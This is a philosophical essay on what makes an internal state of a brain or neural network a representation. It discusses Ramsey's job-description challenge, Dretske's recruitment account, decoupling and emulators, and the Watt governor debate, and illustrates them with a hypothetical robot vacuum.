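# When an internal state counts as a representation of the world

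## What is being asked when we ask whether an internal state represents the world?

In neuroscience, psychology and artificial intelligence, a representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, usually outside the system. Researchers use the idea to explain how a rat finds its way through a maze or how a program recognises a road sign. In *Intro to the Symposium*, which opens a special issue on representation in neuroscience and AI, Sprevak and Fallon find that all three fields use the term but share no account of what it means.

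Consider a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner, adapted from *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025). A neural network turns camera pictures of a living room into motor commands. Inside the network are two numbers, one that rises as the robot nears the window and another that rises as it nears the door. What would make these numbers a representation of the robot's position, rather than just numbers that vary with it? Until we can answer that, it is safer to call them an internal state. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) uses this neutral term for any measured state of a system that may or may not represent something.

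### Two questions about one state

*Representation Reconsidered* (Ramsey, 2007), a philosophical study of how cognitive scientists use the notion of representation, separates two easily confused questions: how a physical structure comes to function as a representation, and how something that already functions as one gets its particular content.

For the vacuum cleaner, the question about function is whether the two numbers do the job of standing for a position, or whether they are only a link in a chain of causes, like the spring in a bumper that reverses the motor on contact. The question about content takes the job for granted. It asks why the numbers are about the robot's place in the room and not about its distance from the charging dock, or the light falling on the camera, when all of these may vary together. Ramsey's complaint is that philosophers worked so hard on content that many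 took a theory of content to be a theory of representation. One could explain in great detail why the numbers would be about position without having shown that they represent anything. (He presses the point against states that merely respond to a stimulus and pass the effect on, which he classes as causal mediators.)

It is fairly clear from everyday objects that representing is a kind of job. In the book's first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey imagines driftwood that the tide has arranged, by chance, into the shape of the route to a nearby lake. The driftwood represents nothing until a walker uses it to find the way, and then it is a map. Ward (2026) states the general principle that something is a representation if and only if it plays a certain functional role within its system. It is hard to say what that role is, because the vacuum cleaner has nobody inside it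 to read a map.

Suppose the numbers do represent position. The physical states that store them in the robot's memory are then the vehicle of the representation, the thing that does the representing. These states have physical properties, such as a voltage and a place in a circuit. The content is what the vehicle represents, for instance that the robot is one metre from the window, and it can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate.

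If someone covers the camera, carries the robot into the hall and sets it down, the numbers in its memory still give its position as by the window, and it turns into a wall. This is misrepresentation, because the state has a content and the content is wrong. Wiping the memory would cause a different kind of failure, because no representation would remain to be wrong. Ramsey holds that the possibility of error is part of our ordinary understanding of representation. If a theorist defined a technical notion of representation that left no room for error, we would conclude that the theorist's states were doing something other than representing. The possibility of error also lets an observer explain the collision by a false representation instead of a faulty motor.

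A world model is an internal structure that represents the state or the workings of an environment. In the vacuum cleaner, it would be the robot's place on a simplified floor plan. Li and colleagues require only that the system represent the current state of the world, not that it be able to simulate the effects of its actions. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a "model" usually covers both the current state and those effects.

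### Neural networks, probes and interventions

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits takes in a 28 by 28 pixel image as 784 numbers and outputs ten numbers, one for its degree of confidence in each digit. Layers of simple units lie between the input and output. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as "replace anything negative with zero". The result is the unit's activation. The list of activations in a layer is the usual candidate for an internal state that represents something.

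The network's weights start out random. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired one, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and shifts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over many examples. Engineers choose the task and the measure of error, but nobody decides what any activation will stand for. Researchers have to find that out, whereas in an ordinary program the label "position" on a variable at least records what the programmer intended.

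Researchers have two basic tools. The first is a probe, a simple function, typically a weighted sum, that they fit to predict some feature of the world from the network's activations. To probe the vacuum cleaner, a researcher would record its activations at many known positions, fit the function, and check it on fresh recordings. If the probe predicts well, the activations hold the position in an easily readable form, but the network itself may not read it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) criticises the habit of declaring a variable "represented" as soon as the probe scores well, and cites earlier work in which probes recovered a signal from models that lacked the relevant structure.

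In an intervention, researchers set an internal state to a chosen value and observe what changes downstream. Li and colleagues recount a case from 2017, in which Alec Radford and his co-workers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activation tracked whether a review was favourable. When they held that unit at zero, the network wrote text that human readers judged negative, and when they held it at one, the text was positive. The unit accounts for only this one aspect of the output, since it did not by itself determine which character came next. The matching experiment on the vacuum cleaner would be to write in the numbers for "near the door" while the robot is at the window, and see which way it turns.

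### Information, usefulness, format and use

Probes and interventions can give different results because the word "represents" can refer to several conditions. Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguish four: an internal state carries information about something, the information is useful, it is in a usable format, and the system uses it.

Their example is a rat running a maze for food. A state in its brain carries information about the texture of the walls if it depends statistically on that texture. This information is useless for getting through the maze, however easy it is to read off. If the rat looks for a place to climb out instead, the same state becomes useful without having changed. The location of the cheese is useful to a rat looking for food, but the brain might hold it in a tangled form that later stages of processing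 cannot extract. This happens in vision, where the retina's signals contain the information needed to tell objects apart, but the brain must do a lot of processing to make that information explicit. Even a state that gives the cheese's location explicitly might have no effect on where the rat runs.

From these aspects Baker and colleagues build three levels at which researchers work, and they decline to rank them.

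At Level 1, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This definition suits computer scientists who want to study the mathematical properties of a network's layers without first arguing over which layers count as representations. But it doesn't allow for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on prism glasses reaches to the wrong side of a cup, yet their visual states carry as much information about the cup's location as anyone else's.

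Level 2 requires information that is useful, in a usable format, or both, and most probing belongs here. It supports accounts of how a system could do what it does. It also introduces the possibility of error. Suppose that a brain area responds to faces and occasionally to an electrical outlet. By the standard of Level 1, it correctly represents "face or outlet", but if the task is recognising people, its response to the outlet is a mistake. Level 2 may be all that matters to an engineer who wants to retrain a network for a new purpose, since it makes no difference whether the original network used the information. The weakness of Level 2 is that the researcher supplies both the task and the standard for what counts as readable. Two researchers who start from different tasks can attribute different contents to the same state, and Level 2 provides no way to decide between them.

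Level 3 concerns what the system uses, and the typical evidence is an intervention. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many of its cells carry information about direction, but manipulating one visual area, MT, changes the monkey's decisions. A study at this level can show how the system works and which state caused a particular error.

Even so, a state's causal role does not settle its content. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the snap of the tongue, but they still dispute whether the state is about food or about small moving things. Not every causal role counts as representing, either. Baker and colleagues observe that a stroke can also change the frog's behaviour, but not through any content. In Ramsey's terms, an intervention partly answers the question of function but leaves the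 question of content largely open. Strictly requiring present use also excludes states that matter only later, such as a foreign phrase that someone has learned by sound and will one day understand.

Baker and colleagues informally polled a small number of visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference on computational neuroscience. Some said they thought about representation in terms of use but published on usability, and nobody reported the reverse.

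### How researchers apply the word

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, studied usage more systematically. They described experiments and asked people to apply the word "representation" rather than define it. Of the 736 people who completed the survey, the analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Each read four short accounts of brain recordings made while volunteers looked at pictures of faces and other objects, then rated on a seven-point scale whether the brain's response was representing the stimulus, carrying information about it, being about it, responding to it, processing it or identifying it.

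A large majority in every discipline agreed that cognition involves representations, but they were much less sure whether a particular brain response to faces was one. Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted that the brain was responding to the faces, processing them and carrying information about them. Their average answer on "representing", "being about" and "identifying" was close to "neither agree nor disagree", and answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposed camps. The respondent's field made little difference, accounting for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers in the first of the four studies, compared with about 20 per cent for the choice of description.

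Favela and Machery also varied the descriptions they gave participants, to see what would change their answers. It made little difference whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole brain area. Psychologists were readier to speak of representation when the area responded only to faces and not to houses, but among neuroscientists the effect was too weak to count. Evidence that the area served a wider network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on whether people said the area represented faces. The last study described an area that normally responds to faces but responded once to a house. Philosophers generally hold that whatever can represent can misrepresent, but the neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject the description of this response as an error.

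Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is imprecise and may not even separate representations from natural signs such as smoke. They say science should either reform the concept or eliminate it, but do not choose between the two. The inference that the concept is imprecise is less secure than the data, because a respondent who ticks the middle of the scale may instead have a demanding concept and want more evidence than a short account of some recordings provides.

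Richmond (2023), a philosopher who later worked with Baker on the three levels, accepts the finding in a commentary under the same title but disputes what follows from it. The survey asked scientists to sort brain responses into representations and everything else. Their hesitation would be a reason to reject the concept only if sorting were its only use, or if its other uses depended on sorting. Scientists also model misinformation as a virus and traffic as a fluid, and both ideas are productive because they let scientists use helpful mathematics. A survey asking whether traffic is a fluid would miss this contribution. Judging the concept of representation would require studying what scientists can do with it, such as which predictions it allows them to make.

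The reply is a good defence of talking about representation in research. It is less helpful for deciding whether this vacuum cleaner has a model of the room or only behaves as if it had one, because Richmond sets that distinction aside.

### What depends on the answer

The question is whether the notion of representation helps explain anything, not just which word to use. Ramsey's first chapter imagines a theorist who claims that representations cause disease, but who uses "representations" to mean viruses and bacteria. The theory may explain a great deal, but the notion of representation explains none of it. The same could be true of a theory about a brain or a network. Sprevak and Fallon report that John Krakauer and Ramsey make this charge against some recent work in neuroscience, arguing that an account in terms of causal mediators would explain and predict just as much. If they are right,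 calling the vacuum cleaner's two numbers a representation adds nothing to a description of the wiring.

If the numbers do represent position, however, saying so should let us make predictions that we could not make from a record of past behaviour. Two robots might clean the same room equally well, though one steers by its place on a floor plan and the other has stored a turn for each camera view from its training. If both have to return home from a spot that neither has visited, the robot with the plan should find a route, provided it can still work out where it is. If it goes wrong, its mistake should make sense for the position its numbers give. The other robot's training gives us no reason to expect a sensible turn.

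Li and colleagues remark that the crucial question in disputes over world models is often whether good performance will carry over to conditions outside the test. Researchers expect a representation of the real mechanism to help with this, but so far this is only an expectation. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) traces it to research on how networks learn causes. The paper proposes to test directly for such a representation by giving a trained model new tasks and checking whether it learns them as if it relied on the rules of the world in question.

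## What does the job-description challenge demand?

Ramsey thinks that anyone who claims to find representations in a brain or a computer should explain what those representations do there. He calls this task the job-description challenge. Biologists had a similar account of genes. They had an idea of what genes do before they knew which molecules did it, so they knew what to look for in the cell.

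The task is harder for representations than for genes. A biologist can describe in chemical terms what a gene or an enzyme does. The jobs we ordinarily give representations are informing, denoting and standing for things, but it is not obvious what a neuron, or a number in a robot's memory, would have to do physically to count as doing any of these.

### Content has to matter

The main demand is that a state's having content be relevant to what the state does. A state can have both content and effects without meeting this demand. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, gives the example of an opera singer whose voice breaks a glass. Her words have a meaning, but it may have nothing to do with why the glass breaks. If the two numbers in the vacuum cleaner turn its wheels the way her voice breaks the glass, we have no reason to mention their content when explaining how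 the robot moves.

Ramsey leaves open exactly what "relevant" means. On a strict reading, the content itself would have to cause something. This requirement is hard to meet, because on many theories a state's content depends on its relation to distant objects or past events, and these seem unable to affect what happens inside the system now. For now, Ramsey asks only for some account of how the state functions as a representation.

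*Demands on a representational theory* illustrates the demand with a pump. Suppose a biologist calls some structure in the body a pump, but says that it only absorbs a chemical compound. We would object that a pump has to move material from one place to another, and that she has described a sponge. Similarly, if a neuroscientist says that a group of cells represents a face, but the only role he gives the cells is to pass a signal along, he has described a relay rather than a representation.

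The challenge is easy to meet for a compass. The needle counts as a representation because a traveller uses its position to find north. Its dependence on the earth's magnetic field explains only what it represents. But Ramsey admits that the compass is a poor model for the mind, because it needs a person to read it. If we explained how a brain represents by putting a reader inside it, we would then have to explain how the reader understands what it reads.

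### The conditions on an answer

*Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) gives names to two of the conditions that Ramsey places on any answer to the challenge. The Pre-Theoretic Constraint requires that the states a scientist calls representations share some features, though not necessarily all, with things we already recognise as representations, such as maps, books, memories and compass needles. People expect certain things of whatever is called a "representation", just as they do of whatever is called a "pump", and a scientist who uses the word is entitled to those expectations only if the state behaves accordingly.

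Ramsey doesn't think we can reduce this condition to a definition. He suspects that short definitions fail because our ordinary concept of representation covers loosely related cases with no single essence. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed that X designates Y, relative to some process, if the process takes X as input and then behaves in a way that depends on Y. Ramsey replies that his digestion takes a cold beer as input and then behaves in a way that depends on what he has eaten, so by Newell's definition the beer would designate his earlier meal. Ramsey prefers to describe in detail what a state does and then ask whether we would recognise this as representing. He accepts that the answer is partly a judgment call.

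Ward also calls the challenge the Goldilocks Constraint, because an account can fail in two opposite ways. First, it can leave the act of representing unexplained, as an account with an inner reader does. Ramsey makes this complaint about Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who explains representation by the biological functions of the mechanisms that produce and "consume" it. He says we know what it is for an animal to consume a signal, but it is far from clear what it is for one part of a brain to do so, though he concedes that one reading of her theory may meet the challenge. Second, an account can reduce representing to something so ordinary that it turns up everywhere, or so unlike representing that the account has explained it away. Newell's definition has this fault. Ward reads the constraint slightly more broadly, adding that an account should not be so demanding that it excludes states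 that scientists usefully regard as representations.

Ramsey wants to know whether some part of a system actually works as a representation, and whether we explain anything better by treating it as one. He warns against confusing this challenge with two questions that have trivial answers. One is whether we can describe a system in representational terms. We always can, since we could describe even a rock as acting on the belief that it should sit very still. The other is whether we have to describe the system that way, and we never do, because we could in principle describe everything in terms of physics.

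### The argument against receptors

A receptor is a state that some condition in the world reliably activates. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular angle, and neuroscientists commonly say that these cells represent edges. Neural network researchers often say, similarly, that a unit represents the image feature it responds to. Ward reports Ramsey's argument that this use of "represent" fails the challenge.

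Many things respond reliably to particular conditions. The immune system reliably reacts to infections, but we don't say that it has the job of representing them. Smoke reliably accompanies fire, and rust reliably indicates that iron has met water and oxygen, but neither involves a mind. If reliable response were enough for representation, nature would be full of representations. The claim that cognition involves representations, which many people regard as the central discovery of cognitive science, would mean only that cognition involves states that particular conditions trigger. Ramsey calls this a "remarkably boring thesis". Even the behaviourists, whom cognitive science is supposed to have replaced, could have accepted it. Ramsey points out that some of them, such as Clark Hull, proposed internal states that played much the same role. He concludes that receptors are only causal mediators,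 or relay switches.

Ramsey's argument is convincing up to its last step. It shows that responding reliably to edges is not sufficient for representing them. But a cell that responds to edges might also do something else that qualifies as representing. To conclude that the cell represents nothing, Ramsey needs the further premise that the theories he criticises give receptors no role beyond responding reliably. Most replies to him attack this premise.

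### Recruitment because of what a state indicates

The most developed attempt to show that receptors can represent is older than Ramsey's book. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske agreed that a state which merely indicates something does not represent it, because indication cannot be wrong. Rupert sets out the underlying definition, on which an active internal unit v carries the information i, where i is the smallest set of conditions such that at least one of them is certain to hold (P(i | v) = 1). Suppose that a farmhand has a unit which is normally active when a cow is present, but sometimes also when a horse is. The unit carries the information "cow or horse", which is still true when a horse activates it.

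Dretske thought that learning could turn such a state into a representation. The farmhand's unit might become active and happen to cause him to fetch a milking stool. If a cow is in front of him, the action succeeds, which strengthens the connection between the unit and fetching the stool. If a horse is there instead, the action fails and the connection is not strengthened. After enough repetitions, the unit controls the fetching of stools because it indicates cows. In Dretske's view, it has then acquired the function of indicating cows. The probability that a cow is present when the unit is active may still be less than one, but when a horse activates the unit, it fails to perform that function and misrepresents the horse as a cow.

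This account also gives content an explanatory role. Dretske distinguished the triggering cause of an action, which sets it off on a particular occasion, from its structuring cause, which explains why the system contains this chain of events rather than another. The triggering cause is purely physical. Activity in the unit moves the farmhand's legs, and the unit's relation to cows plays no part in this. But that relation explains why the unit's activity leads the farmhand to a milking stool rather than a saddle. So what the state indicates is relevant to what it does, as the challenge demands. Ramsey himself says that Dretske asks exactly the right questions.

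### Why Ramsey thinks this is still a relay

Ramsey answers that a state can meet Dretske's conditions and still do nothing that resembles representing. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, reports Ramsey's main counterexample, the firing pin of a gun. The pin reliably responds to the trigger and sets off the round, and the gunsmith put it there for this reason, but nobody would say that it represents the pulling of the trigger. A spark plug in a car has a similar place between the accelerator pedal and the drive shaft. In both cases the reliable connection explains everything that happens, so we can leave content out of the explanation without losing anything.

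Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* describes Ramsey as arguing that Dretske relies on a false principle. A component can be in a mechanism because it carries information without having the function of carrying information, since the mechanism may exploit only the reliable connection on which the information depends. A related objection is that a malfunction need not be a misrepresentation. A firing pin that jams, for example, has malfunctioned but has not misrepresented anything. Dretske can explain why a recruited state counts as malfunctioning when a horse sets it off, but to call this a misrepresentation he must already assume that the state's function is to represent.

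Rupert thinks that these criticisms overlook the most important part of the theory. Dretske counted a state as a representation only if it was installed for its reliability through learning within the organism, which changes the organism's own behaviour. The firing pin doesn't meet this requirement, because a gunsmith chose it and no learning took place in the gun. This is a fair reply to the example, but it leaves the more general worry about whether having been put there by learning makes any difference to the job a state does now.

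### One hidden unit

A trained neural network is a good test case for this because its parts are there as a result of learning. Suppose such a network controls the vacuum cleaner in a house with a staircase. One of the network's hidden units (a unit in a layer between the input and the output) is active when the camera shows the top of the stairs, and a connection from this unit to a motor unit makes the wheels reverse.

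After each example, backpropagation, the usual training method, changes the weight on this connection by −η × a × δ. The hidden unit's activation is a, the rate at which the robot's error would grow if the motor unit received more input is δ, and η is a small number that sets the step size. If the hidden unit is silent, a is zero and the weight stays the same. If the unit is active and the robot should have reversed harder, δ is negative and the weight increases. So the connection grows through examples in which the unit was active and reversing was the right thing to do, mostly when the robot was near the stairs.

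This comes close to what Dretske describes, because the unit has gained control of the wheels as a result of the correlation between its activity and the presence of stairs. Dretske usually has in mind an indicator that exists before it acquires a use, whereas training a network also changes the unit's incoming weights, so its sensitivity to stairs and its control of the wheels develop together. This difference doesn't seem to count against the unit, since its correlation with stairs still explains why its connection to the wheels grew. Suppose the owner buys a black rug, of a kind that never appeared in training, and the unit becomes active and the robot backs away. On Dretske's account, the unit has misrepresented the rug as a staircase.

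Ramsey would ask what the unit does when the robot backs away. The camera picture raises its activation, and the activation reverses the wheels. An engineer who knew the weights could predict this for both the rug and the stairs without assuming that the unit is about stairs. Many real robot vacuums do the same job with a small infrared sensor under the front edge, which stops the wheels when the floor drops away. The manufacturer chose the sensor because it responds reliably to drops, and few people would say it does more than trip a switch. The hidden unit has a different history, but it links an input to a movement in the same way.

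I think most readers will side with Ramsey about this unit as described. Dretske's account explains why the unit has its connections, and it may even be the best account of what the unit would represent if it represented anything. But it doesn't identify anything the unit does beyond passing a signal on. However, the example describes only one unit and one movement. In a real network, the same activation might feed many later calculations, and we would need to know what they do with it before deciding whether the unit represents anything.

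### Classical models and neural networks

Ramsey does think that some theories meet the challenge, namely those in what he calls the classical computational theory of cognition. This theory treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules, as in a conventional computer program. He finds two kinds of representation in it. The first arises because large calculations consist of smaller ones. A program that works out an average adds up the numbers and then divides the total. The state it passes from the first step to the second has to stand for a total, or the first step would not be addition. The second kind arises when a program uses a model. For example, a program might try out routes on a floor plan of a room before sending a robot across it. To understand why this works, we have to take the symbols on the plan as standing in for the furniture.

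Ramsey finds no such role for most of the representations in connectionist models, an older name for neural networks used as models of the mind, or in much of neuroscience. Some of them are receptors. For others, researchers say that the network's weights, taken as a whole, contain its knowledge of the task. Ramsey calls this the tacit notion of representation and rejects it too. He accepts that the weights dispose the network to give the right outputs, but argues that having a disposition is different from representing something.

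He first had these doubts as a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, when researchers there were developing connectionist models. He kept asking how the internal nodes were supposed to work as representations, and often got a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing?" He accepts that brains may well work as the networks do. If so, he argues, psychology has been moving away from representation without noticing, and even ordinary talk of people's beliefs may turn out to describe nothing real.

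Sprevak accepts that Ramsey has shown Dretske's conditions to be insufficient, but not that the newer theories lack representations. Neuroscientists usually treat an edge detector as one part of a larger model of the scene, rather than as a detector on its own. They explain the animal's success by supposing that activity in the cell stands in for the edge when the animal infers what is in front of it. Ramsey found this role convincing in classical theories. Sprevak adds that Ramsey's own distinction between function and content works against him. A cell's reliable response to edges may explain why it is about edges, while its place in the larger model explains why it counts as a representation.

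This criticism of Ramsey's argument seems right, and it weakens the case for a general verdict against neural networks. But it doesn't establish that any particular network meets the challenge. That requires showing that the system draws conclusions from an inner model, not just that researchers usually describe it that way. The stairs unit isn't part of such a model.

### Should ordinary intuitions bind a science?

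Rupert's objection is more basic. He doubts that a scientific idea of representation has to fit our ordinary one in the way Ramsey wants. Scientists can define a relation as they like and then test whether the models that use it predict and explain the data. They have often kept a word while changing much of what they believed about the thing it names. If the best models of the mind contain states that lack some feature we associate with representations, that is a discovery about representations, not necessarily a reason to stop using the word.

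Rupert also thinks the argument from ubiquity proves too much. Electrostatic forces act throughout nature and help explain how cells copy the information in DNA, but it would be absurd to conclude that the concepts of molecular biology explain nothing themselves. The explanation depends on the larger structure in which the common ingredient appears. Rupert therefore proposes that a detector becomes a mental representation when it belongs to an architecture that explains intelligent behaviour, helps to produce behaviour directed at the thing it detects, and has this role because of processes distinctive of cognition, among which he includes backpropagation.

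Rupert reports that Ramsey put his worry differently in correspondence. Ramsey complained that the states pass a cause along inside a mind just as they do outside one, and not merely that their ingredients are common. Rupert replies that they do much more inside a mind. An edge detector, for example, helps a person see a table, and the person may then put a cup on it or push it against the door to keep out intruders. Rupert claims only that Ramsey's argument does not rule out such representations in human minds, not that he has proved they exist there.

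Rupert and Ramsey disagree less than they first seem to. Rupert grants that scientists cannot call just anything a representation, and he expects mental representations to be capable of error and to have at least some of the other features we associate with the word. Ramsey allows technical notions that depart from common usage, as long as we can still recognise the states as representing something. They differ over how closely a technical notion must resemble the ordinary one, and over how far we can settle this before the science is finished.

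The stairs unit seems to meet Rupert's second and third conditions, since it guides the robot's behaviour around stairs and backpropagation gave it this role. Whether it meets the first depends on whether backing away from a staircase is intelligent behaviour. If an engineer copied the final weights into a second robot by hand, the copied unit would do exactly what the original does, and it could fail the third condition only because of where its weights came from. So in this case the third condition concerns the unit's history and doesn't answer Ramsey's question about what the unit does now.

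### Receptors in organisms

On Ramsey's reading of scientific practice, researchers believe that reliable response is enough for representation. They should then say that firing pins represent triggers, but they don't. Akagi explains this by adding a background requirement to the receptor notion. On this account, scientists attribute representations only to systems they see as organisms. To see a system as an organism is to attribute goals and behaviour to it and to believe that it contains mechanisms that serve the goals by producing the behaviour. Within such a system, a state represents a condition if the condition reliably causes the state and the state has a function in one of those mechanisms.

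Frogs qualify easily and guns do not. Herbert, a robot that MIT engineers built in the 1980s to wander round their laboratory collecting empty soda cans, is a borderline case. Most people would say, not quite seriously, that Herbert wants to collect cans, and Akagi expects them to be about as serious in saying that its sensors represent the cans. A system's goals also help determine what its states represent. We say that the frog's cells represent flies, although pellets set them off too, because flies matter to a frog's survival and pellets don't.

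The proposal fits the way researchers talk about hidden units. Akagi says we readily attribute the goal of cleaning a floor to robot vacuums, so we should find it natural to say that the stairs unit represents stairs. If we took the network out of the robot and ran it on a desktop computer with a folder of photographs, we might be less inclined to say so, although the unit would respond to the same pictures in the same way. Akagi's account is about when scientists attribute representations, and he says it leaves open whether the attributions are correct, so this is not the serious defect it would be in an account of what representations are. Researchers can use the account to answer the charge that they believe something absurd, but not to find out whether their network represents anything.

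### One verdict or many

Critics have also asked whether the challenge is clear enough to have an answer. In *What Is the Job of the Job Description Challenge?*, Klein and Clutton (2021) separate two things that people may mean by the semantics of a representation. Esoteric semantics, in their terms, concerns its relation to the world, such as the relation between the stairs unit and the stairs. Exoteric semantics concerns its meaning within a computational framework. They distinguish three ways of looking to cognitive science for an answer to Ramsey, and argue that two of them make the challenge trivial, meaning that we can answer it but learn nothing interesting. They believe much of the recent literature has concentrated on these two.

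On the reading they prefer, the challenge concerns how the two kinds of semantics interact. They expect the answers to differ from case to case, and they find that some cases meet the challenge. If they are right, no single verdict applies to neural networks as a class. We then have to ask Ramsey's question about a particular state in a particular network, and consider in detail how the rest of that network uses the state.

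## When does a state stand in for something, and when does it merely pass a cause along?

Ward finds that philosophers largely agree that representations are states that stand in for something else, but not on what standing in requires. A football coach who plans a move by sliding coins across a table uses the coins in place of absent players. A doorbell button connects the visitor's finger to the bell, but it doesn't stand in for either. The difficulty is explaining this difference without mentioning the coach.

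### Acting on what is not there

John Haugeland, an American philosopher, gave the stand-in idea its best-known form in *Representational Genera* (1991). A system often has to fit its behaviour to some feature of its surroundings. If it can always sense the feature, it can respond directly and needs no internal stand-in. If the feature is sometimes absent, something else has to guide the behaviour. Haugeland called this stand-in a representation, and he called the feature it replaces its content. He also required a representation to belong to a wider scheme in which similar states would systematically stand in for other things.

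The robot vacuum cleaner faces both situations. While its camera shows the top of the stairs, a unit that responds to the image can reverse the wheels, so the robot needs nothing to stand in for the stairs. The charging dock, however, is out of sight behind two walls. If the robot takes a sensible route to the dock when its battery runs low, rather than wandering or following a fixed routine, some internal state must be standing in for the dock's position.

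Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, in *Doing without Representing?* (1994), used the same idea to describe which problems call for representation. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if it involves things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, or if it requires a system to respond to a property whose instances have no physical feature in common. Valuable objects, for example, share no look, sound or smell, so a burglar could not find them with a simple detector. Clark and Toribio were replying to researchers who had offered simple robots and machines as evidence that intelligence can do without representations. A machine that solves an easy problem without representations is little evidence that representation-hungry problems can be solved the same way.

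This argument shows at most that a system that solves a representation-hungry problem contains a stand-in somewhere. It doesn't identify which state is the stand-in, and it leaves open whether systems that face only easy problems also have representations.

### Strong and weak decoupling

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) argue in *What does it mean to represent?* that a state which represents something must be able to do so in that thing's absence. They use the example of a row of falling dominoes. The fall of the second tile reliably indicates the fall of the first, and it knocks over the third. But to explain why the third tile falls, we need only mention the second, because its fall already contains whatever effect the first tile had. We gain nothing by adding that the second tile represents the first. Requiring that a state can represent something absent also allows for error, as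 when the sight of a rope triggers someone's representation of a snake.

A state is strongly decoupled if it performs its function while its target is absent or has no influence on it, as the robot's stored position for the dock does. A state is weakly decoupled if its target is present and affects it but does not determine it from moment to moment. For example, someone watching a bird fly behind thin branches sees it only in glimpses, but their estimate of its path continues smoothly between them.

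Other writers use "decoupling" for different relations, and Ward catalogues several. Some mean that a system can respond in different ways to the same stimulus. An animal that sometimes flees from a noise and sometimes ignores it is decoupled in this sense. Ward points out that this flexibility may help to identify systems that represent, but it doesn't tell us which of their states are representations.

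### Emulators

The clearest case of strong decoupling is the emulator, which the philosopher Rick Grush described in *The Architecture of Representation* (1997). An emulator is a mechanism that responds to a controller's commands with much the same feedback as the thing being controlled.

When a person reaches for a cup, the brain sends a command to the arm, and signals about the movement take a noticeable fraction of a second to come back from the eyes and muscles. A fast movement may be half over by then. If the brain also sends a copy of the command to an emulator, it gets a prediction immediately and can correct the movement without waiting for those signals. The brain can also hold the arm still and keep sending commands to the emulator to predict what would have happened. Grush thinks this is how people imagine moving.

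He later developed the idea with the Kalman filter, a method engineers use to estimate a changing quantity from imperfect measurements. For a single quantity, the estimate follows this rule:

new estimate = (1 − K) × (old estimate + predicted change) + K × measurement

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the measurement gets. Suppose the vacuum cleaner estimates that it is 2.00 m from the window, then commands its wheels to move it 0.30 m further away. It predicts a distance of 2.30 m. The measurement from the camera picture is 2.40 m. If K is 0.2, the new estimate is 0.8 × 2.30 + 0.2 × 2.40 = 2.32 m.

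Depending on K, the same rule can make the estimate a receptor, a stand-in, or something in between. When K is 1, the estimate copies the measurement, as a receptor would. If someone covers the camera, K drops to 0 and the estimate changes only with the robot's own commands, so it is strongly decoupled. When K is between 0 and 1, the room influences the estimate but doesn't fully determine it.

The robot can still cross the room with its camera covered and turn before it reaches the far wall, because its estimate of its position changes as its real position does. If the wheels slip on a wet floor, the robot turns too early, because the estimate puts it closer to the wall than it is. Even Ramsey accepts that models used this way are representations.

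### How the Watt governor works

The most famous disputed case is the governor, which James Watt used in the eighteenth century to keep steam engines running at the constant speed a cotton mill needs. In a steam engine, steam drives a heavy flywheel, which drives the machinery. Without a governor, the flywheel speeds up when the fire burns hotter or a machine is disconnected, and slows down when the load increases.

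The flywheel turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at the end. As the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and raise the arms, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. The engine slows, the arms sink, and the valve opens again.

When the speed is steady, so is the angle of the arms. Suppose that an arm of length l makes an angle θ with the vertical while the spindle turns at ω radians per second (a full turn is about 6.28 radians). The pull T along the arm has to support the weight of the ball, so T cos θ = mg, where m is the ball's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s². The pull also has to keep the ball moving in a circle of radius l sin θ, so T sin θ = mω²l sin θ. Together these give

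cos θ = g / (lω²)

If the governor's spindle turns once for each turn of the flywheel, ω is also the speed of the engine. With arms 0.3 m long, a speed of 7 radians per second gives an angle of about 48°, and 8 radians per second gives about 59°. Below about 5.7 radians per second, the right-hand side is greater than 1. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the equation no longer applies, and the arms hang straight down at any speed in this range.

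### Does the arm angle represent the speed?

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made Watt's governor famous in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). He contrasted it with an imaginary computer-controlled governor that measures the speed, compares the result with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. The imaginary device passes symbols for speed from one step to the next. Watt's governor does the same job without these steps, and van Gelder suggested that cognition might be more like Watt's device.

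Van Gelder's test was whether describing a part as a representation explains anything we could not explain before, and he thought that for the governor it did not. An engineer can describe the governor completely with equations for how the arm angle and the engine speed change together. The angle affects the speed through the valve while the speed affects the angle, and van Gelder found this relationship "much more subtle and complex than the notion of representation can handle". He added that the neat correspondence between angle and speed holds only when the engine has settled at a steady speed.

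Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the arm angle does represent the speed. In his analysis, representation involves a state, the thing it stands in for, and a consumer that uses the state to deal with that thing. The valve must respond to the engine's speed, but a spinning flywheel cannot by itself set a valve to the right opening. Watt added the arms because they turn the speed into a form the valve can use.

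This is a good explanation of why the arms are there, and van Gelder's equations don't provide it. But much the same explanation could be given for Ramsey's firing pin. Haugeland's version of the stand-in idea also counts against Bechtel. The engine's speed is never absent while the governor is working, so nothing has to stand in for it.

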